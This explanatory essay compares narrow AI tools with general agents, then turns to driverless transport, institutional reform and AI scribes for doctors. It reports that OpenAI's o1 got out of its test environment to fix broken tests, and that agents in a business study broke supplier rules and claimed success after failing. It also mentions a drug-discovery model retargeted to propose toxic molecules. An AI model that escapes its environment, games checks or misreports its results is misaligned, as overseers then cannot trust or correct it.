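| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | No | No | Yes | 1 |
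| GPT-3, an early large language model | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| o3, a later model that reasons at length | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| A driverless car | Yes | No | If it drives as well as an expert | 1 or 2 |
| A machine that could replace people at most intellectual work | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

A Tier 1 system would have to pass a safety audit. For Tier 2, the developer would have to quantify the risk of major harm and get regulators to approve it. For Tier 3, the developer would have to prove mathematically that people can control the system and switch it off. Nobody can yet prove this for a large neural network, so for now the rule would amount to a ban on Tier 3 systems.

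The institute overstates the benefits of tool AI when it says such systems can save "millions of lives per year on roads". The World Health Organization counts about 1.2 million road deaths a year, so even preventing every crash would not save millions.

In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that a safety guarantee should be a number with a reason to believe it. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is such a number, and the company needed millions of miles of fairly similar driving to establish it. A general agent may meet a new kind of task every day, which makes it hard to know what to count.

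Aguirre accepts that doing without general agents would delay some medical cures, and that narrow tools would still displace many workers over years. He argues that people can build more powerful systems later, once they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone would still get the benefits. But about 60 million people die every year, and those who die during the wait would get none of them. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster is, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

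According to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre's 2026 essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, describes the pressures on companies as races to capture users' attention, win their emotional attachment, automate work and reach superintelligence. His remedies include limits on access, external guardrails, international cooperation and legal liability. If liability made a company pay for harm its agent caused, a tool that asks permission might become the cheaper product to sell.

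The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would keep AI's generality and skill but remove its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system treats a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that the sentence is true.

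A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent took an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was above a threshold. The threshold would have to be very low, because a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk, would cause one serious harm a day on average. Somebody could also make the system part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and writing a few lines of code to carry out the answers. Bengio's design therefore needs rules about who may use it and how.

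### Why narrow tools are easier to test

A police force has a more immediate reason to care about this choice, because it has to know whether its software works. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that narrow tools are safer partly because they are harder to build. The developer of a face-matching system has to define a correct match, collect labelled photographs and measure the errors before having a product to sell. By then the developer knows how often the system fails and can check whether it fails more often for some ethnic groups.

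An officer can start using a general-purpose language model to summarise witness statements as soon as somebody has written a prompt. But a summary could leave out the fact that matters even if every sentence in it is true. There is no agreed standard for a good summary, so there is no simple error rate to calculate. The model's performance on one police task may also be a poor guide to its performance on another.

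Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow AI has caused harm in criminal justice, but researchers could at least measure its flaws. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. One system got 34.7% of darker-skinned women wrong, while none got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. A follow-up audit found that all three companies had reduced their errors.

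Relins and Birks propose using a narrow tool wherever one could do the job and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. They expect that many tasks won't have a suitable one, because the training data don't exist, the task is too new or the tool would cost too much. A police force that then chooses a general model should record why. Giving a general model an interface that only summarises statements doesn't make it a narrow tool, because the model can still fail in all the same ways.

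They also want police forces to pause operational use of general models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. This demand is much stronger than the preference rule and rests partly on doubts about human review. An officer can't tell what a summary leaves out without reading the whole file, and then the summary has saved no time. If each sentence in the summary links to the matching part of the recording, the officer can quickly check what is there, but not what the model left out. Review is more practical in some other work, such as writing code that has to pass a good set of tests, where checking is far quicker than doing the work.

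Narrow systems can still be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-discovery model to seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The model was neither general nor autonomous, so under the Future of Life Institute's scheme it would need only an audit. Aguirre makes a related point when he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, since the chainsaw is easier to control but can still cause serious injury.

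### Why agents may win anyway

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives the best-known argument against relying on tool AIs, and the argument is partly economic. If a job takes 1,000 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take more than eight hours. A rival whose AI needs no approval will finish sooner and pay less in wages. As the AI's advice improves, the person has less reason to overrule it, so the firm will be tempted to stop requiring approval.

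Gwern also argues that a system that can choose which experiment to run, which example to study or how long to work on a problem will usually learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever its developers supply. Even a chess program makes such choices when it selects which lines of play to examine, although they affect only its own calculations. Developers who want the best possible tool may therefore end up building something like an agent into it.

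The development of language models partly supports Gwern's argument. The models got most of their knowledge by learning to predict a fixed body of text, without choosing any of it, which counts against the argument. But developers then added reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and gets a score, and this made the models much better at long reasoning and at using software.

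*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason why the distinction may not last. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. The user can refuse, but would then have to accept a result that the tool has calculated to be worse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers could keep their systems tool-like. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs also become more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Their argument is a serious problem for Karnofsky's proposal, but it doesn't support building agents. Yudkowsky and Soares think very capable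 agents would probably kill everyone, and they want governments to stop companies from building them.

Customers seem to want systems that act. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 functions that developers had published for agents to call, such as searching the web or sending an email, and estimated their use from download counts. Between November 2024 and February 2026, functions that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use to 65%. General-purpose functions, which let an agent operate a whole browser or computer, drove the increase. Downloads don't show what the agents went on to do, and about 90% of them were for software development, where people can often undo a mistake. Still, this is roughly the trend we would expect if Gwern's argument is right.

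Agents have also become far more capable since most of these arguments appeared. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

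Agents can now do long and difficult work, so the better reason to prefer narrow tools is reliability. METR could check the answers to the 27-hour tasks, and an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if someone can check the result and try again. That success rate would be unacceptable for something like a brake, which has to work every time.

### The cost of one tool per task

Each narrow tool is a separate expense. Suppose, using invented figures, that a police force could spend £500,000 building a narrow tool for one task and £50,000 testing it, or £1,000 setting up a general model for the same task. Without testing, the general model is 550 times cheaper. Proper testing costing £300,000 would bring its total to £301,000, still less than the narrow tool's £550,000. But Relins and Birks point out that test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. One retest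 would raise the general model's total to £601,000, making the narrow tool cheaper unless it also needs rebuilding.

For a force with 200 small tasks, the narrow tools would cost £110 million, and testing the general model once for each task would cost about £60 million. The force would probably do neither, so its realistic options would be an untested general model or no AI. A rule favouring narrow tools may therefore affect only a few large and important tasks.

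A narrow tool may also fall behind general systems soon after somebody has paid for it. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods of search and learning, given enough computing power, had eventually beaten methods that relied on human expertise in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model tuned on medical material, scored 86.5% on a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4, a general model without that tuning, by changing only how they prompted it.

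But Sutton's lesson is about learning methods, and a general method can produce a narrow tool. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, shogi and Go, yet each trained version played only one game. AlphaFold learned from a huge amount of data, but it only predicts the structure of molecules.

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, tested whether agents built for programming could run a company. They set up a fictional firm in real business software and tried two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent using Claude scored above 80% on ten easy jobs, such as finding the cheapest supplier. As the jobs involved more decisions and constraints, it began to break the rules. When it was told to order only from American suppliers, for example, it wrote code that searched the suppliers' names for words such as "American" or "Northern",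 although the database recorded each supplier's country. The agents almost always reported success, even when they had failed.

A purchasing function that listed only suppliers with a US address would have prevented this mistake, whichever model was using it. Ivanov and colleagues agree that such guardrails will matter in the near term, but point out that each one addresses only one kind of failure, and they expect general methods to work better eventually. The 2026 models are much better and might well have checked the country, but a programmer could add the restriction quickly, and it would still work when a model failed to check.

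### Making the surroundings simpler

That purchasing function makes the job easier without making the agent cleverer. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this approach "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can move and work. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi applies the word to any surroundings that people have adapted to suit a machine's limited abilities. One of his examples is the dishwasher. Engineers built a closed box with racks, in which spraying hot water is enough to clean plates, rather than an android that could scrub them at a sink.

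An envelope reduces the number of situations a machine has to handle. Suppose 20 facts about a street can each be true or false, such as whether it is raining, whether a cyclist is alongside or whether a child might run out. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. If a tunnel, a fence and a ban on other traffic settle 15 of them in advance, only 2⁵ combinations remain, or 32, and engineers can test each one. The numbers are only an illustration, because real conditions vary by degree and some combinations never occur, but each fact the designers settle still removes a large share of the cases.

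Driverless metros show how much less capability a narrow task can require. The French city of Lille opened one in 1983, when computers had a tiny fraction of the power of a modern phone. Waymo didn't open its driverless car service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix, and its cars needed cameras, radar, lasers and machine learning.

On a modern metro of this kind, the rails do the steering. Each train reports its position to a control system, which tells it how far it may travel before it would get too close to the train in front. The computer on board keeps the speed low enough to stop within that distance:

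**stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a**

Here v is the train's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is how quickly the brakes slow the train. At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), with a delay of one second and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the train needs about 270 metres to stop. It only needs data on where its permitted distance ends, and doesn't have to identify what is ahead. If it loses contact with the control system, it stops.

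| | Driverless metro on a closed track | Driverless car in mixed traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | The rails do it | Software does it |
| Obstacles | Signalling locates other trains, and barriers keep most people out | The car must detect vehicles, people, animals and debris |
| Others on the route | Trains under the same control system | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who may break the rules |
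| When something is wrong | Stopping is usually safe | Stopping may block a junction or lead to a rear-end crash |
| Destinations | Stations on the line | Most addresses in the service area |
| Main expense | Tracks, tunnels and stations | Software, sensors and vehicles |

The machinery in the envelope can fail too. In June 2009, part of the Washington Metro's detection equipment stopped registering a train standing near Fort Totten station. The control system treated that stretch of track as empty, so the next train, running automatically with a driver aboard, kept going. The driver hit the emergency brake too late, and nine people died. The crash resembled those at the back of a motorway queue, except that the fault lay in the track equipment.

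### Who pays for the envelope

A new underground line often costs more than $100 million per kilometre. The United States has about four million miles of public road, so building closed tracks equal to 1% of that length would cost more than $6 trillion at that price. Converting an existing line is cheaper, but Paris took about five years to make Line 1 of its metro driverless while keeping it in service, and it put doors along the platforms at all 25 stations. Train doors have to line up with the platform doors, so the operator can no longer run trains with a different door layout on that line.

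Platform doors also prevent harm unrelated to how well trains are driven. *The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides in South Korea* (Chung, Kang and colleagues, 2016) estimated that installing them reduced suicides at stations by 89%. A train with much better sensors could not achieve this, because it can't stop in time for somebody who jumps just in front of it.

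Metro passengers give up the freedom to travel from door to door. Enveloping an ordinary street for driverless cars would also restrict people who aren't passengers. Peter Norton's history *Fighting Traffic* (2008) describes how American motoring groups campaigned in the 1920s to make "jaywalking" an offence on streets where people had walked freely and children had played. Driverless cars could lead to a similar campaign. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told Bloomberg in 2018 that governments should ask people to be "lawful and considerate", so that developers need not prepare for somebody crossing the road on a pogo stick.

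Floridi worries that because machines are inflexible, people may gradually rearrange their lives around what machines can handle, without ever deciding to. A small child or a blind pedestrian may not be able to adjust, however reasonable the new rules seem to everyone else.

Adapting a site to suit a machine is cheapest where access is already restricted. The mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless lorries at its Australian iron mines in 2008, long before any ran on public roads. The public doesn't pass through a mine, and one company can decide where everybody walks and fit every other vehicle with a transmitter.

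An office can change how it collects information so that a narrow tool can handle it. A benefits office that accepts applications as ordinary letters needs a system that can interpret almost anything. If applicants fill in a form with fixed fields instead, a simple program can apply most of the rules, and engineers can test it thoroughly. But applicants then have to work out how to describe their circumstances in those fields. Someone with an unusual job or family may get the wrong decision unless a member of staff still has the time and authority to consider a letter.

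### How far the road comparison goes

Automatic braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, and a Waymo car drives well although it can do nothing else. So the crashes that tired drivers cause are not a reason to build a general agent. For preventing crashes, this evidence supports Drexler's case for bounded services, and it fits Aguirre's view that a system can be very useful without having all three of the properties he identifies.

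Evidence from driving supports narrow tools better than it supports Karnofsky's tool AI. An emergency brake that calculated the best action, displayed it and waited for approval would be useless, because the driver would hit the car in front before reading the message. Real emergency brakes and driverless cars work by acting on their own within a narrow job. People who propose "tools" often want the machine to do only one thing and also want a person to approve what it does. On the road, there is good evidence for keeping the job narrow, but human supervision has worked much less well.

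The comparison doesn't hold for work that nobody can describe in advance. Drivers do much the same job billions of times a year, and everyone agrees that a collision is a failure. A detective doesn't know whether the next step will be a phone record, a soil sample or a long interview, and a wrong theory can look like progress for months. Narrow tools can match fingerprints or search for number plates, but much of a detective's skill lies in deciding what to look for. If a person keeps making those decisions, as Aguirre would like, the police have better tools but still depend on the judgement of someone who may be exhausted.

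Crash data also can't settle whether Karnofsky, Aguirre and Bengio are right to fear very capable agents. Road crashes are frequent and mostly small, so engineers can learn from them and improve the next version. A general agent that escaped human control might do something irreversible, and engineers would have no series of earlier cases to learn from.

For work that needs a general model, developers can still limit what it may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. It suggests that an independent body could issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. Developers can also restrict an agent's action space, which is Stein's term for the functions it may call. A shop might let an agent read orders and issue up to 200 refunds a day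 of no more than £50 each, but give it no access to a browser or any other account. Nobody could list everything customers might write to this agent, and its replies would be as hard to test as Relins and Birks say. But if the software enforces those limits, the shop can't lose more than £10,000 a day in refunds, however badly the agent behaves.

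## Does more capable AI help institutions reform, or let them put it off?

Officials who expect AI to solve a problem have less reason to fix it themselves, and those who buy AI to run a bad process may stop trying to improve the process. But AI can also do some of the tedious work of reform, such as reading thousands of pages of rules to find the ones nobody needs. Each of these effects has some evidence, mostly weak. The best measurements come from doctors' paperwork. The US government cut the requirements and hospitals later brought in AI, but neither has saved doctors much time so far.

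### Did any government wait for driverless cars?

*Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) examined how companies promoted driverless cars. Tesla, General Motors and John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, all cited the roughly 1.25 million people who die on the world's roads each year, and Krafcik predicted that automated vehicles would save that many lives annually. Bailey and Erickson objected that the cars depended on clear road markings, which many countries don't have. They also argued that promoters had "largely silenced" discussion of other ways to prevent deaths, such as roundabouts and lower speed limits.

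They give many examples of the promotion, but none of a government that dropped a roundabout because of it. They also acknowledge that engineers and policymakers were still working on Safe System measures, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the discussion had gone silent. Zipper predicts that if companies present driverless cars as a cure for crashes, nervous officials will have "a new excuse to dither" over unpopular decisions such as removing traffic lanes, but he doesn't name an official who has done this.

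A convincing case would need a measure that was ready to go ahead, officials who rejected it because of the technology, and good reason to think that they would otherwise have approved it. Sunnyvale, a city in Silicon Valley, comes closest. The regional transport agency was considering turning two of the six lanes of El Camino Real, a main road, into bus lanes. At rush hour, buses took 70 to 85 minutes from Palo Alto to San Jose, and the bus lanes would have saved 25 to 35 minutes. Driving the same route would have taken 37 to 44 minutes instead of 36 to 40.

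In February 2015 the city council voted 4–3 to oppose the bus lanes, according to Streetsblog San Francisco's *Fantasizing About Self-Driving Cars, Sunnyvale Opposes El Camino Bus Lanes* (2015). It preferred another of the agency's options, which kept buses in ordinary traffic and would have saved passengers four or five minutes. David Whittum, who voted with the majority, said that autonomous cars would drive closer together and stop causing congestion, so spending heavily on bus lanes was "a very 20th century idea". Jim Davis, also in the majority, wanted the city to look for "new and innovative ways" to travel.

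If either man had voted the other way, the result would have changed, so the prospect of driverless cars could have decided the vote. But the majority also worried about the effect on the rest of the city, and Palo Alto's council had already opposed the lanes. The vote was only a recommendation to the transport agency, which had not yet chosen a design. Anyone who voted to wait for driverless cars waited a long time, because Waymo didn't start carrying the public in parts of Silicon Valley until 2025.

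Two other cases are weaker:

| City | Role of driverless vehicles | Other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nashville, 2018 | Opponents of a new light rail system called it obsolete, and one councillor proposed autonomous vehicles instead | Rushed and secretive planning, a dispute over the cost, and the mayor's resignation |
| Atlanta, 2025 | The mayor had suggested driverless pods as an alternative to rail on the Beltline, a loop of trails around the city | Opposition from residents, and a decision to build rail on a different section first |

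Nashville's voters rejected the plan by 64% to 36%, according to TransitCenter's *Derailed* (2020). The plan would have passed only if more than a fifth of those who voted against it had voted for it instead, and it seems unlikely that so many opposed it because they expected driverless cars. TransitCenter, which campaigns for public transport, attributes the defeat much more to the planning and to the mayor, who pleaded guilty to felony theft and resigned two months before the vote.

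Atlanta's mayor, Andre Dickens, asked publicly whether transport on the Beltline might mean "autonomous vehicles like pods", the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. His administration later withdrew its support for extending a streetcar along the eastern side, citing equity, housing and passenger numbers on the southern side, according to Axios' *Mayor Dickens puts Beltline Eastside Trail transit on back burner* (2025). The Beltline's managers have since planned a year-long trial of autonomous shuttles on a two-mile route, Urbanize Atlanta reports.

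Badger (2018) reports in *Pave Over the Subway?* that opponents of transit projects used similar arguments in Indianapolis and Detroit. Indianapolis voters still approved a new transit tax in 2016. Randal O'Toole, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Badger that he had thought public transport wasteful long before anyone got excited about driverless cars. The technology gave people like him another argument against projects they would have opposed anyway.

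So politicians clearly do use driverless cars as a reason not to build things, but Sunnyvale is the only place where there is a fair chance that this changed a decision. All of these cases concern public transport, and none involves the kind of safety measure Zipper has in mind. The reasons Los Angeles redesigned very few of its dangerous streets had little to do with robotaxis. The American Planning Association reports that one official in a survey of American city officials admitted to "a bit of a wait-and-see attitude", but the survey was about preparing for driverless cars, not about postponing other work.

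### When waiting makes sense

Waiting for better technology can be reasonable. Badger reports that Frank Chen, a venture capitalist, begged cities not to build light rail until the economics of self-driving cars were clearer. A rail line is expensive and takes decades to repay its cost, so a city could lose a lot if something better arrives before then.

Most road safety measures repay their cost quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a raised crossing costs $100,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm a year. It pays for itself in two years, so the city should build it even if driverless cars will make it useless in ten. A rail line that costs $2 billion and brings $80 million a year in benefits would need 25 years. If robotaxis replaced it after ten, it would have repaid only 40% of its cost. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for quick, cheap changes that prevent crashes.

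Even for rail, the case depends on whether robotaxis can replace it. Badger reports that a highway lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour and that automation might quadruple this. With 1.4 people in each car, the average for Waymo trips in California, 8,000 cars would carry about 11,000 people an hour, compared with more than 50,000 on the best rail lines. Few American lines are nearly that busy, however, so this argument applies in Manhattan but leaves the question mostly open in Nashville.

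In *The "Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete" Argument*, the transport consultant Jarrett Walker (2026) argues that cars take up too much space to replace public transport in dense cities, whoever drives them. He also cites an estimate that a Tesla robotaxi in New York would cost about $0.66 a mile, against $0.34 for public transport. He thinks more people now find the case against public transport persuasive because they have ridden in robotaxis and mostly see empty buses. He expects small towns and rural areas to get robotaxis last, although people there could benefit most, so a council there that waits for them may wait a very long time.

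### Automating a bad process

Institutions can also avoid reform by automating a process they should have changed. In *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate* (1990), the management writer Michael Hammer argued that companies were wasting computers on speeding up procedures designed for paper.

His main example was the Ford department that paid the company's North American suppliers. It had more than 500 staff, and managers expected new computer systems to cut that number by about 20%. Then they found that Mazda, a smaller company partly owned by Ford, did the same job with five people. Before paying, Ford's clerks had to match the purchase order with the record of what had arrived and the supplier's invoice. They spent most of their time on the cases where these didn't agree.

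Ford got rid of the invoice. Under the new process, a buyer entered each order in a shared database. When the goods arrived, a clerk at the loading dock checked them against the order and either accepted them, which triggered payment, or sent them back. The department shrank by 75%. The new process also needed computers, but most of the gain came from removing a step that the original plan would have automated.

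Hammer worked as a consultant and chose successful examples. In a 1993 book, he and James Champy estimated that 50% to 70% of companies that tried this kind of redesign didn't get the dramatic results they wanted.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described a similar pattern in how factories adopted electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts, so the factory worked much as before. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then put the machines in the order the work required, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

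The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity rose rapidly during the 1920s. Much of the delay was sensible, because an owner with a working steam-powered factory had no reason to knock it down. David's account supports both sides, because electricity achieved little in the old buildings, but the new layout was impossible without electric motors.

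Simple arithmetic explains why automating one step often disappoints. If a step takes up a share s of the total time and a machine does it k times as fast, then:

**new time = old time × (1 − s + s ÷ k)**

Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, gives the example of the US government's personnel office, which keeps federal employees' retirement records on paper, underground, in Boyers, Pennsylvania. AI could extract the data from scanned files, but staff would still have to find and handle the paper. Suppose a case takes 60 days, six of which are spent extracting the data. Making extraction ten times as fast with AI would cut the total to 54.6 days, and even instant extraction would cut it only to 54. Keeping the records in digital form from the start would remove the retrieval as well. Lewis warns that badly run agencies will use AI to "automate their dysfunction more quickly".

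### Layers of rules

Jennifer Pahlka, who has worked on government technology since the late 2000s, says processes get this bad because legislators and officials keep adding rules and seldom remove any. New Jersey's unemployment insurance operates under 7,119 pages of active regulations, she said in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*. Staff may manage in normal times, but in a crisis the number of claims can rise ten- or twentyfold. Under President Eisenhower, she says, federal agencies regularly looked for steps they could drop, a practice called "work simplification".

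Rules also become stricter as they pass down through an organisation. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, uses a federal law on information security as an example. It offers about 300 security measures, and a software team is supposed to choose the ones its project needs. But each layer of managers has to approve the choice, most managers can't judge it, and nobody gets into trouble for demanding all 300. Teams therefore spend months on irrelevant measures and have less time to test whether the software is secure.

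The same thing can happen to rules about AI. The Postal Service has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Pahlka pointed out that a strict reading of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, would have required the Postal Service to let people opt out of having machines read their addresses.

An AI system that could apply all 7,119 pages of rules correctly would help claimants, but it might also make the rules less likely to be simplified. Once the complexity stops causing delays, voters and officials have less reason to complain about it, and legislators can add rules with almost no downside. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether it happens.

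Max Molden, writing for Econlib in 2026, starts from the same assumption and predicts the opposite. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot to gain can organise more easily than the public, so stable countries gradually accumulate rules that benefit such groups. Germany's tax advisers, for example, earn their living from a complicated tax code, so they have good reason to lobby against a simpler one. If AI could prepare tax returns cheaply, the advisers would lose income and have less to spend on lobbying. Molden expects them to fight back before that happens, perhaps by persuading the government to require a certified professional to approve every AI-prepared return.

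Cheap AI would therefore weaken both supporters and opponents of simpler rules. On Olson's theory the opponents matter more, because they are the organised ones, which favours Molden. But the opponents may win the fight over certification before they lose much income, and taxpayers would then be left with both the complicated code and the advisers' fees.

### What AI has done for reformers so far

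AI can clearly help with the reading that reform requires. San Francisco worked with a Stanford laboratory to use AI to search nearly 16 million words of city law for reports that officials must write, many of them obsolete. The city found 528 required reports and marked 140 for elimination, according to the Cato Institute's *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence*. This search would have taken people a very long time, which is probably one reason the obsolete reports had survived.

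Many other claims about AI and reform are forecasts, although enthusiasts often present them alongside results:

| Where | What has happened | What remains a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | The city found 528 required reports and marked 140 for elimination | That the same approach would work for federal regulations, which are about six times as long |
| Honolulu | Residential permits took 70% less time after the city introduced automated checks for mistakes in applications | That federal energy permits could speed up as much |
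| US patent office | Examiners have a search tool that finds similar documents | That approvals will be faster |
| US tax agency (IRS) | Small in-house teams are moving tax records to newer systems | That one person with AI agents could rebuild the whole institution |
| Germany | Nothing yet | That tax advisers will lose their influence |

Honolulu's result is the most impressive, but the Cato Institute, which favours lighter regulation, doesn't say how long permits took before, over what period they got faster or what else the city changed. If Honolulu also hired staff or simplified its forms, the software explains only part of the improvement. Still, catching mistakes before an application joins the queue seems a good use of AI, because it removes a cause of delay instead of speeding up the correspondence that follows.

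The most ambitious forecast comes from Sahil Lavingia, who works on the IRS database that holds every American's tax records. The database dates from 1962 and runs on millions of lines of code that few programmers can still read. In Every's *After automation*, he argues that institutions used to need a crisis before they changed because no single person could get through all the work, and that AI agents now can get through it. He gives no figures on progress. The technical part of his claim is quite believable, since agents can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person days. But a rebuilt database would still have to apply the same tax law.

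Pahlka makes the same distinction. She told ChinaTalk that AI can rewrite a law but can't get the new version passed, and that "there are constituencies for every dumb thing". But she thinks AI can make the politics easier by producing a specific alternative. Nobody has written a much shorter set of unemployment rules for New Jersey's legislators to vote on, so it's untested whether they would accept one.

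The fate of another IRS project supports her view that politics is the harder part. In 2024 the agency launched Direct File, a free tool for filing tax returns. An in-house team built it, testing and improving it quickly, and as far as Pahlka knew the team didn't use AI. In a survey, 90% of users rated it excellent or above average. But commercial tax-preparation companies opposed it, and the government closed it before the 2026 filing season. A more capable AI model could have built the tool faster, but it would not have prevented the closure.

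### Doctors' notes

American doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Much of this paperwork is writing notes, and the rules seem to matter more than the software. In 2018 Lance Downing and colleagues compared clinics in several countries that used the same electronic records system. Notes in the United States were, on average, nearly four times as long as those elsewhere.

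One reason was billing. To charge for a more complex visit, a doctor had to record a set number of details about the patient's history and physical examination, whether or not they mattered. In January 2021, the government dropped this requirement for ordinary office visits and let doctors base the charge on either the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time they spent. This was a clear example of institutional redesign because it removed the work instead of speeding it up.

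Nate Apathy and colleagues studied what happened next, using records from about 300,000 doctors and other clinicians at 389 organisations. They reported in 2022 that notes had not become meaningfully shorter and that clinicians spent about as much time in the records system as before. But the share of visits charged at the highest level rose by more than a fifth, to about 10%.

Doctors and their employers evidently knew about the new rules, because they used the part that brought in money. To shorten the notes, someone would have had to rewrite the templates, retrain the staff and persuade the hospital's lawyers and billing department that a brief note was safe. The 2021 change didn't make anyone responsible for this. This fits Pahlka's description of how caution builds up in an organisation, except that here the caution remained after the rule was gone. However, the study had no comparison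 group and covered only the first few months, so habits may have changed more since then.

An AI scribe instead records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, ran a randomised trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. For two months, a third of them used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third used a rival, Nabla, and the rest wrote notes as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the comparison group, while those with DAX Copilot showed no significant change.

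For a doctor who spends 90 minutes a day on notes, 9.5% is less than nine minutes. The scribe drafts the notes, but the doctor still has to read and correct them, and doctors in the trial reported that the drafts occasionally contained errors that mattered. The trial used early versions of the scribes, from the winter of 2024–25, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But if doctors can't trust the drafts enough to skim them, checking will limit how much time any scribe can save.

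The scribes may improve doctors' wellbeing more than their schedules. Both tools in Lukac's trial showed signs of reducing burnout. In a second randomised trial, Majid Afshar and colleagues gave a scribe to 66 doctors and other practitioners in three waves of 22, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. The scribe reduced exhaustion and time spent on notes but did not significantly increase professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360. Participants in both trials knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own burnout, so some of the improvement could be relief at getting help.

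A larger, non-randomised study comparing more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not also found modest time savings. Rebecca Mishuris, a co-author, thinks the savings are too small to fully explain the changes in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Perhaps doctors find it less tiring to talk to a patient without typing at the same time, a benefit that measuring minutes per note would miss.

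So far, the scribe has the better record. It saved a little time in a randomised trial, while the 2021 rule change saved almost none in its first months. But giving a doctor a scribe is easier than changing what a hospital expects a note to contain, and the 2021 reform did not change those expectations. Most doctors seem to have gone on meeting the old requirements, so the reform's results don't show that cutting requirements fails.

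Scribes could also make the underlying problem worse. Doctors who have to type every word have at least some reason to keep their notes short. A longer note takes little extra work when software writes it, but the next doctor still has to find the important sentence in it. Weinberg said that technological fixes buy time, and hospitals could use that time to shorten their templates, though they may feel less need to now that doctors are complaining less.

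The two approaches would work well together. A clinic could remove the sections nobody needs from its template and have the scribe write the shorter version, which would also leave the doctor less to check. To find out how much each change contributes, researchers could randomly assign doctors to the short template, the scribe, both or neither. They should also measure how long colleagues take to read the notes.

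## How can a developer or funder compare the options?

A developer or funder can first check roughly whether a technology is likely to solve the problem, then estimate how many lives each option would save. For each option, they need one estimate for the whole project and another for what their own contribution would add, because the two can rank the options differently.

### Three rules for technological fixes

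In 2008, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for judging when a technology will work as a fix, using the vaccine as their model. Vaccination succeeds in the United States despite a "notoriously dysfunctional" health system, while no method of teaching children to read has clearly beaten the others, according to *Experts detail the 3 rules for technological fixes* (2008).

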